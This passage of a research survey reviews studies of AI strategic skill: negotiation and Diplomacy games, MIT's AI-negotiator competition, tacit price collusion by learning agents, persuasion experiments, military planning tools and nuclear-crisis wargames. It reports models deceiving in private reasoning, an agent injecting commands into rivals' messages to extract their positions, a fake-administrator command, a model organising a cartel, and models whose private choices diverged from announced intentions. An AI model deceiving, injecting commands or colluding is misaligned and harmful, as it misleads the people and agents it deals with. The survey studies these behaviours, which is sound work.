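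Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human negotiations brought the models closer to the human pattern. Nobody tested whether this helped them win, and a model could apologise as often as people do but at moments when an apology wouldn't work.

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, compared the results of humans and language models as well as their style. In their game, four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two regions. Players can make private, non-binding deals and send troops to help each other. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the human's place.

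| | Humans | Average of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Humans won nearly twice as often as the average model but did about as well as the best one. They bargained harder and gave away much less. According to the paper's summary, humans were significantly less reliable than the models, but that difference is clear only against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gap in reliability between humans and the average model could be due to chance.

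The models' private reasoning showed deception in 20% of their negotiations, and in 31% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In a larger set of games between models, a model normally won 22.2% of the time, but only 12.3% when forbidden to negotiate. Its win rate rose to 30.9% when it was told to bargain more aggressively and 32.7% when it was told to deceive when necessary. Those gains came against opponents that accepted most offers outright, and people might be harder to pressure.

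### Bargaining over prices, leases and jobs

Board games reward winning, whereas in business both sides usually do better with a deal than without one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The final published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan.

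Another language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents reached agreement more often. They also earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain from trading concessions. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more.

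These findings are compatible. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and earns 50 points per deal, while a cold one closes 70% and earns 55. The warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 38.5. Warm agents may also earn less per deal because they close low-value deals that cold agents would lose, rather than because they haggle badly.

The winning agent's instructions required it to write down its goals, its walk-away point and what the other side might want before it negotiated. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

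A different agent claimed the most value by inserting commands into its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, but its counterparts' satisfaction was in the lowest 4%. Duffy and colleagues found a similar weakness in Diplomacy, where a fake administrator's command softened a hostile player's attitude in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. Both results show skill at exploiting software, and a human counterpart would probably ignore such commands.

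### Trials with real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* let AI agents trade employees' belongings in an office marketplace. According to NDTV, it ran for a week in December 2025 with 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the participants, and then its agents listed items, haggled and closed deals without human help. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

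VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the stronger model got better terms. Agents running on Claude Opus completed about two more deals on average than those running on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each price difference is more than a tenth of the average price, yet participants with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The buyers and sellers were colleagues trading cheap goods, so they had little reason to bargain ruthlessly or cheat.

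Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller advantage in simulated retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. One agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer hoped to spend $500. It had won a discount on the usual $1,000 price but failed at the more basic task of judging what the deal was worth to the buyer.

Walmart has used Pactum's software to negotiate with human suppliers over contracts that are too numerous for its buyers to handle individually. A 2022 Harvard Business Review article reported that in a pilot, the software reached agreement with 64% of 89 suppliers and saved about 1.5%. This is good evidence that automated bargaining can be worth using. However, Walmart's size may have helped it get those agreements, and no human buyers negotiated a matching set of contracts.

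When Vaccaro and colleagues first reported on the MIT competition, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations against the agents, with prizes for good results. That part of the competition also had no human negotiators in the agents' place for comparison. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, had humans and language models play the same bargaining games, and the two groups did about equally well overall. Specialised programs that updated probability estimates gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

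### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

AI systems can also cooperate without negotiating. Suppose two petrol stations each make £10,000 a week when both charge high prices and £6,000 when both charge low prices. If one undercuts the other, it makes £16,000 that week. But if the rival responds with a two-week price war, the first station makes £4,000 less in each of those weeks. Undercutting gains it £6,000 and then loses it £8,000, so both stations make more by keeping prices high.

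In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs can collude on prices without communicating or being told to cooperate. Each program set prices for a simulated firm and learned from its profits. The programs typically achieved 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to punish cheating, although this took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

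Language models need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pairs of GPT-4 agents kept prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. In real markets, a study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

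An alliance between people or states requires much more than the pricing programs did. They did not choose their partners, make promises or agree on how to divide the gains. They could see a rival's price cut immediately and respond in the next round. A state that promises to defend an ally may not have to keep that promise for decades, and the ally could lose a war if the promise is broken. The vending-machine cartel that Claude Opus 4.6 organised was closer to an alliance, because the model proposed terms to its rivals.

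Alliances between copies of one system could work differently from other alliances, since copies of Cicero seemed to have little need to talk. People who deal with several copies should not assume they will compete as separate firms would.

### How much of the skill comes from games

Little of the bargaining skill in these experiments seems to have come from mastering games. The models that played Diplomacy without a planner had no special training for the game, and their scores correlated at 0.65 with their ratings on LMArena, the general leaderboard. In the MIT competition, every agent used the same model, so the differences between them came from their written instructions. The winner's instructions resembled advice in negotiation textbooks, which a language model can follow because it has learned from text.

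"Training on text" is a loose description, however, because developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem. They rarely publish the full list, which may include games. Games and bargaining probably draw on some of the same reasoning, since performance in GENSTRAT's card games predicted earnings in a contract negotiation. But ordinary instruction training made Qwen3-4B a better negotiator than training on games did.

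The relative value of text and game practice probably differs by skill. Text gives a model polite phrases, common bargaining tactics and some idea of what people want. Game practice may help it calculate what an offer is worth, though a solver or written reasoning can also help. It is unclear which source helps more with keeping trust over several years, because none of these experiments followed the same negotiators for that long.

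## Persuasion

Most negotiations involve changing someone's mind, but researchers can also study persuasion separately by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. In 2025 and 2026, these experiments found that language models can persuade people better than paid humans and even debate champions can, at least in text. The experiments also give some evidence about where this skill comes from, but little of it suggests that the source is strategic games.

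### How models became persuasive

The largest experiments come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In these, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions 41–52% more than a 200-word persuasive message did.

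The researchers trained some of the models for conversation themselves, so they know what that training contained. They started with open models that had learned from general text and trained them further on 100,000 ordinary dialogues. This further training included no practice at games or persuasion, yet even a model with 8 billion parameters moved opinions by about 6 points.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
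|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different further training | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a program that predicts what will persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | 0.3, within chance |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
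| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

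Game programs also evaluate possible moves by predicting the final result, so a method like theirs did help. But its predictions came from conversations with real people rather than self-play, so it needed no simulator.

Telling models to use facts worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked worse than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Poker and Diplomacy don't reward players for producing 25 checkable claims in nine minutes, so practice at them is unlikely to teach this skill.

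### Models against paid persuaders and debate champions

Earlier comparisons of language models with human persuaders had conflicting results, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes largely to differences in context. When the models won, it may have been because the humans had little incentive to try.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in an experiment with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions, and human persuaders earned money for talking them into assigned answers, some of which were wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When the persuader argued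 for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no clear overall advantage over humans, so the result depends on the model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compares frontier models with much stronger human persuaders than trivia players. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with either a person or a model, without knowing which.

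| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

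The AI's lead came from the speed and length of its messages. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI might have no advantage in a spoken debate with equal time for each side.

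In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. People were deciding what to do with real money, but the stakes were very small. The canvassers were also working by text message, which may not be their strongest medium.

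### What happened to accuracy

Models that make many claims also make more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

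False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Models' false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. A developer could therefore probably make a persuasive model more truthful without losing much persuasiveness, but listeners' reactions would give the developer little reason to do so.

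### How long the effects lasted

One month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. For the later study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people from the charity experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

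### Persuading people who expect lies

Participants in the political experiments had no particular reason to distrust their partner, whereas everyone playing the party game Werewolf knows that someone is lying. A few players are secretly werewolves, who know each other's identities and eliminate a villager each night. By day, the survivors discuss who the werewolves are and vote to remove a suspect. The werewolves have to deflect suspicion, and the villagers to persuade each other of the truth.

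Most tests include only AI models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on Google DeepMind and Kaggle's leaderboard in January 2026. This ranking doesn't show how the models would do against people.

*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did include people. Its system watches the human player on video and speaks through an animated face. Sixteen volunteers each played five games with four AI players. The system won 46.8% of its games and the humans won 45.2%, a difference well within chance for 80 games. The system was more clearly successful at avoiding suspicion. Human players voted against it in about one game in twenty, compared with almost nine in ten for the weakest AI player. But each game had only one human, so winning depended mostly on persuading other programs. *The Stackelberg Speaker*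 (2025) reports a similar result with 16 volunteers. The two groups had exactly the same mix of experience, so they may be the same people.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) reports a 67% win rate against novice human players in Avalon, a related game in which a hidden minority sabotages the group's missions. The system played only on the honest side. A separate probability model, trained on records of more than 100,000 games, estimated who was lying, and the language model handled the conversation. The probability model, like ToolPoker's solver, supplied much of the strategy.

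Training on these games can improve play, but not reliably. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when small models were rewarded only for winning, their win rate in Werewolf climbed to about 88% during training and then fell to 38%. A reward for identifying hidden roles worked better, raising one model's accuracy in Avalon from 55% to 78%. Models also learned to steer votes when they were rewarded specifically for that. By contrast, *One Model, All Roles* (2026) reports that self-play raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%, partly because they learned to pose convincingly as villagers. Neither paper shows that practice at Werewolf would help a model change someone's mind about a real issue, such as taxes.

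### One conversation or many months

Shifting someone's opinion in one conversation is different from persuading a wary person over months while friends, newspapers and rival persuaders influence them in the opposite direction. The experiments cover only parts of the second task.

| Situation | Reason to be wary | Rival persuaders | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political conversations | Little | None | Usually under 15 minutes |
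| Quiz with paid persuaders | A warning that advice may not help | None | Ten questions |
| Werewolf with people | Someone is certainly lying | Yes | A few short games |
| Sustained manipulation | Often | Yes | Months or years |

Even in the 2026 experiments, the debaters and the AI argued before different listeners, so each listener heard only one side. The ten-month follow-up measured how an effect faded after contact stopped, but nobody has measured what happens if contact continues.

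Repeated exposure could help listeners resist persuasion and detect deception. In the quiz, Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently resisted one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. In *WOLF*, a test with only models, suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60% as the game went on. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a live game in which middle-school pupils tried to spot an AI player, and their odds of success rose by about a fifth with each round.

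These warnings apply to a persuader who lies often. A persuader who told the truth nearly all the time and saved deception for an important moment would give people much less to notice. A ten-question quiz can't measure how well that would work.

Without evidence on how the effects of repeated conversations combine, even a rough estimate of their total effect varies widely. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every month, each initially moves them 12.9 points, and 40% of the effect remains after one month and 15% after ten. If each conversation only restores what has faded, the person never moves more than 12.9 points. If the effects add up in full, the total after a year is about 40 points. They are unlikely to add up in full, because a listener who has already heard the best arguments has less left to learn. If the listener starts to distrust the persuader, the total could be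 below 12.9 points.

### Whether it matters outside experiments

Sceptics can accept all these results and still expect little change in public opinion. The participants were paid to spend several minutes discussing policy, which most people rarely do with a stranger. If 2% of voters completed such a conversation and responded like the 2026 participants, average opinion would move by about 0.26 points immediately and 0.04 points ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that trusted friends may be more persuasive than the strangers in their experiments.

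Even an effect that fades can matter when people act soon after the conversation. A donor who gives today can't take the money back when the effect fades, and a campaign can time its messages for the week of a vote. Campaigns already pay human canvassers, whose effect in the 2026 study was smaller and faded at least as much. The audience may also be easier to reach than the sceptics suggest, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. So far, studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

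The sceptics' case is strongest for a campaign that has to find strangers and hold their attention, and weaker for a company whose chatbot people already consult every day. Such a company wouldn't need to recruit anyone, and it could influence its users a little each time they came back. An experiment could test this by giving people assistants with opposing slants for six months, telling them about the slants at the start, and changing nothing else in their lives.

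## Military planning and command

One of the developers of the poker systems Libratus and Pluribus founded a company to apply those systems' methods directly to military planning. By contrast, none of the persuasion experiments used a poker or StarCraft system.

### A poker solver at the Pentagon

Tuomas Sandholm founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for government use. That August, the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019). The contract supported the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The technology was meant for uses such as wargames and simulations that explore military strategy. Quartz reported that Pluribus's poker-specific code would not be used in defence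 work.

No results from the contract are publicly known. Military work is often secret, so this doesn't show that the project failed, but nobody can cite it as a successful transfer either. Even success would not have shown that methods developed for poker work in war. A wargame can supply the rules, moves and score that a solver needs, but officers would still have to judge how closely the game resembled a real war.

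A strong simulated enemy is still useful for testing plans, because a plan tested against only one enemy response can look better than it is. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple programs in 50 invented scenarios. A "course of action" is the military term for a candidate plan. When the enemy used one randomly generated response, the side being tested won 92% of the simulated battles. When the enemy generated eight responses and used the one with the best score, the win rate fell to 82%. The scores come from formulas that no military expert has checked, so only the direction of the change means much.

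### What AlphaStar's wins came from

StarCraft II looks more like war than poker does, but a player can win it by controlling units faster and more precisely, not only by planning better. If AlphaStar won mostly through control, its wins are weak evidence of strategic skill.

After AlphaStar won all ten games against Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, DeepMind argued that it had won through better decisions. It pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than Komincz's 390, and took about a third of a second to react. Critics replied that averages don't show how fast a player acts during a fight. Human players make many redundant clicks, which raise their average, while AlphaStar could act in short, accurate bursts in battle. In one game, it surrounded Komincz's army with Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance, and moved damaged ones out of danger. It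 won even though Komincz had Immortals, which are normally strong against Stalkers.

DeepMind limited the later version, which reached Grandmaster rank, to 22 actions in any five seconds. Other conditions also changed, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much the earlier version's speed contributed to its performance.

Vinyals and colleagues also varied the limit on how often AlphaStar could act. Lowering it made the system much weaker, so speed mattered. Raising it also made the system weaker, possibly because it then spent more of its training refining small manoeuvres and less learning varied strategies. The limit did not restrict accuracy, and a player can gain a lot from clicks that always land in the right place.

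The professionals' comments support both sides. Wünsch said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. Komincz said playing it made him realise how much he relied on forcing opponents into mistakes. The results suggest that AlphaStar was a better strategist than most players, but not that it understood the game better than the best ones.

### Better control as a military advantage

This dispute matters less to a general than to a StarCraft player, because no rule in war limits how fast a side can act. Scharre (2023) argues in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that superior command and control, meaning the ability to process information, make decisions and direct forces, is a major military advantage. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, both sides can use the same units, so a program that wins must be using them better. OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than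 7,000 online games. It could time several attacks to arrive together and do just enough damage to destroy a target.

A simple model of combat shows how much such efficiency might help. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War that a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force of 100 can therefore match a force of 120 if each of its units is 1.44 times as effective, since 1.2<sup>2</sup> = 1.44. To match a force of 200, each unit must be four times as effective. Better control can thus make up for a moderate shortage of units much more easily than for a large one. The model assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, which fits a StarCraft battle better than a campaign across a continent.

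Scharre does not expect the game programs themselves to work in combat. OpenAI's researchers had to modify their system by hand whenever the game's developer changed the characters or the map. When an audience picked a poor team for it, the system kept using its usual tactics and played badly. An enemy in a real war would change conditions far more than these game changes did.

Game units also obey immediately. A real order may have to reach a tired brigade over a jammed radio, and the brigade may be out of fuel. A commander who decides in one second instead of ten minutes gains little if the troops need six hours to move. Faster decisions help more in air defence or in controlling a large group of drones, where machines carry out the orders and seconds matter.

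### Drafting plans faster than a staff

Researchers have also used StarCraft II to test planning with language models. For *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) modified the game to represent a US Army battle in which 16 units had to cross a river and seize an objective. They gave GPT-4 excerpts from military doctrine and the position of every unit, including the enemy's. GPT-4 gave each friendly unit one order at the start, and the units followed those orders while the game's built-in AI ran the defence.

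The researchers improved the plans with two standard messages. In the second, they told GPT-4 which unit should take one of the bridges and how to divide the rest of the force, so part of the final plan came from people. They also scored each friendly unit lost as offsetting one enemy unit destroyed, a trade a real commander might not accept.

The US Air Force has since compared AI tools with military staff in a series of experiments called DASH. The second experiment involved planning strikes on a given set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools' mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The third experiment posed harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives its main results.

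| Test | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, 2024 | Best version scored 3.4% below the expert on average and lost more units | One expert, 15 attempts, giving orders throughout the battle |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, 2025 | 97% of the best tool's plans workable, produced in under a minute | 48% workable, produced in about 19 minutes |

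The DASH-3 result is the strongest measured advantage over human planners here, but the comparison favoured the machine. The 97% figure is for the best of six companies' tools, while the 48% figure is for the human plans in general. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, on other caveats. The organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most of the staff had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had also converted the briefing documents and spreadsheets into a form its software could use.

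Some of the advantage would probably remain in a fairer test, because people under pressure forgot details from about 20 pages of briefing documents and the best tools did not. But Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of the 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

A staff also doesn't need every draft to work. If each human plan independently has a 48% chance of being workable, a set of three contains at least one workable plan about 86% of the time. The staff then has to identify a workable one, and faster drafting can make that harder by producing more plans to check. If an officer needs five minutes to check a plan for subtle errors, ten plans take 50 minutes, however quickly the software wrote them.

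### Hypotheses about an enemy

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that machine learning can't supply the reasoning that command requires. Machine learning relies on induction, which draws conclusions about new cases from patterns in past ones. Command decisions need abduction, which means forming a hypothesis to explain what someone has observed. Hunter and Bowen say that induction cannot replace abduction, so more data and computing power will not help. They apply this argument to tactics as well as strategy.

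Suppose an enemy division's radios go silent. An analyst gives a 70% chance that the division is withdrawing and a 30% chance that it has changed its equipment. New reports can move those figures to 90% and 10%, or to 20% and 80%. But if nobody has considered that the silence might be a trick to draw the analyst's own side forward, updating these probabilities won't reveal it. Binmore described the same problem with Newton, who lacked an idea rather than a faster way to calculate.

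The argument is weakest where it claims that learning from data rules out abduction. People also learn from experience, and how a system learned does not determine what it can do afterwards. A language model debugging software performs abduction in the ordinary sense when it meets an unexpected error, proposes possible causes and runs tests to eliminate them. The frontier models in GENSTRAT also played newly generated card games almost perfectly, so they can reason well about a situation that has no exact precedent. War is harder because explanations are harder to test. A programmer can rerun a program in seconds, but a commander testing a theory about a silent division may have to send a patrol.

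Military experiments have given mixed evidence. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College exercise about a Chinese cyberattack. The students never considered Taiwan, and their AI tool, which ran on GPT-4o, didn't bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf call this a failure of abduction. But the students made the same omission, and writing about China often discusses Taiwan, so a lack of precedent can't explain the tool's omission. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and GPT-4o lacks the extended reasoning of newer models.

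*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a better test. It gave 20 current models the documents for ten invented crises and asked for a mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before proposing plans. Another language model marked the answers against a list of 1,257 things that experts said a good analysis should or should not contain.

| Where the required point comes from | Share that models included |
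|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Combined from several facts | 49% |
| Not stated anywhere, so the model must infer it | 33% |

In one scenario, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba and also has orders to prepare plans for regime change. A good analysis should recognise that mixing the two would support US rivals' claim that the operation is really an invasion. Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. The models did worst at looking ahead, such as identifying what the commander would need to know before making a decision.

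The last figure in the table should be close to zero if learning from data ruled out inference beyond the documents. But letting models reason for longer did not reliably raise their overall scores, so longer reasoning alone may not close the gap. The test has no human baseline, and a human staff might also miss many of the inferred points. It also can't give credit for a hypothesis that none of the experts thought of, and forming such hypotheses is the ability Hunter and Bowen care about most. Lafuente-Mercado and two co-authors also work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military.

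The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Hunter and Bowen's. Current models can form hypotheses but often leave out ones experts consider important. Hunter and Bowen also say, in a passage quoted by the Modern War Institute, that command takes "the good judgement to know when to use" each kind of inference. The benchmark tests little of this judgement, because its instructions list the 12 parts of the analysis for the model.

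### Staff work, targets and strategic choices

Military use of language models is most advanced in staff work, such as summarising documents and drafting plans. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, a programme to help military headquarters plan operations with AI. Scale AI's Donovan, the GPT-4o tool used in the War College exercise, runs on a classified network.

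Wilcox and Metcalf also describe a July 2025 wargame in which a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sensible but ignored resource limits. When the players noticed the problem half an hour later, one still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This is one incident, with no comparison team working without AI, but it shows that people can approve a plan without checking it.

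Targeting support is more dangerous because an error can directly kill the wrong people. DASH-2 tested only part of it, since the planners were given a list of targets and had to match aircraft and weapons to them. Deciding what belongs on the list requires identifying each object and judging whether an attack would be lawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, and all three chose some civilian targets. Hunter and Bowen count targeting as part of command, and their interview with the podcast Angry Planet includes the line "Targeting things is a command decision".

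Outsiders often can't tell which kind of work a model has done. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic declined to say whether they had used it. The report did not establish what Claude did, so it is evidence that a military found a use for the model but not that the model planned anything.

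Strategic choice means deciding whether to fight, what to fight for and when to stop. In COA-GPT, DASH and MA-Bench, someone else had already made those decisions. GPT-4 was told to cross the river and did not have to judge whether the objective on the far side was worth the losses. Comparing models with leaders on such decisions would require many similar wars, so researchers have instead put models in charge of invented countries.

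## AI behaviour in simulated international crises

In a wargame, players make decisions in a simulated conflict, and rules or judges determine the results. When language models play, researchers tell each model which country it leads, what has happened so far and, in some games, which actions it can choose from. The model writes its move, usually with its reasons. Once every side has moved, software adds the results to each player's briefing, and the next turn begins.

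Models in these games have often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear war. Researchers disagree about whether this comes from the models, the wording of the briefings or the rules of the game.

### Who decides what a move achieves

In the 1820s, players of Kriegsspiel, an early wargame, worked out the results of their moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires used their own judgement instead, because the tables were too slow. Designers of language-model games also have to choose between fixed rules and judgement. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much this choice affects the consistency of AI judges. He took 378 actions from one of his organisation's exercises, kept the dice rolls fixed, and had the judges rule on every action twice.

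When the judges ruled a second time on the same moves, they changed 3–6% of the outcomes if they started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, and 14–16% if they set the number themselves. In a ten-move game, if the changes are independent, a judge who changes 5% of outcomes would repeat all ten rulings about 60% of the time, and one who changes 15% would do so about 20% of the time. The same crisis can therefore end differently even if the players make the same moves.

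### Two experiments from 2024

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models by having copies of each lead eight invented countries while another model described the consequences of their actions. Stanford HAI reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback, a kind of training that favours answers people prefer. No humans played, so the results can't show whether people would have escalated less.

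*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a simulated US crisis with China near Taiwan. The human players were 107 national-security experts, in 21 teams advising a US president. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams facing the same decisions, but did not play against the experts.

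The game offered 21 possible actions. For 13 of them, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. For GPT-4, the same was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, the researchers could have missed fairly large differences. The simulated teams were more likely to escalate than the human teams in the first move, but showed no clear pattern in the second.

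The simulated teams were less convincing in other ways. Their members rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to discuss their options. Describing every member as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the teams' decisions. When a model had to write out the team's discussion before choosing, its choices became more aggressive and so closer to the experts'.

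### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had the stronger nuclear forces and the other the larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

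Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, publicly announced what it intended to do, and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see. Returning to pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450 and strategic nuclear war was 1,000. Actions at the nuclear levels, which began with nuclear signalling at 125, had a 5–15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. Only the side whose action went further was told that it was an accident.

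| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended games won | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games with a deadline won | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached level 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Times it reached strategic nuclear war | 0 | 2, both through accidents | 1, by choice |

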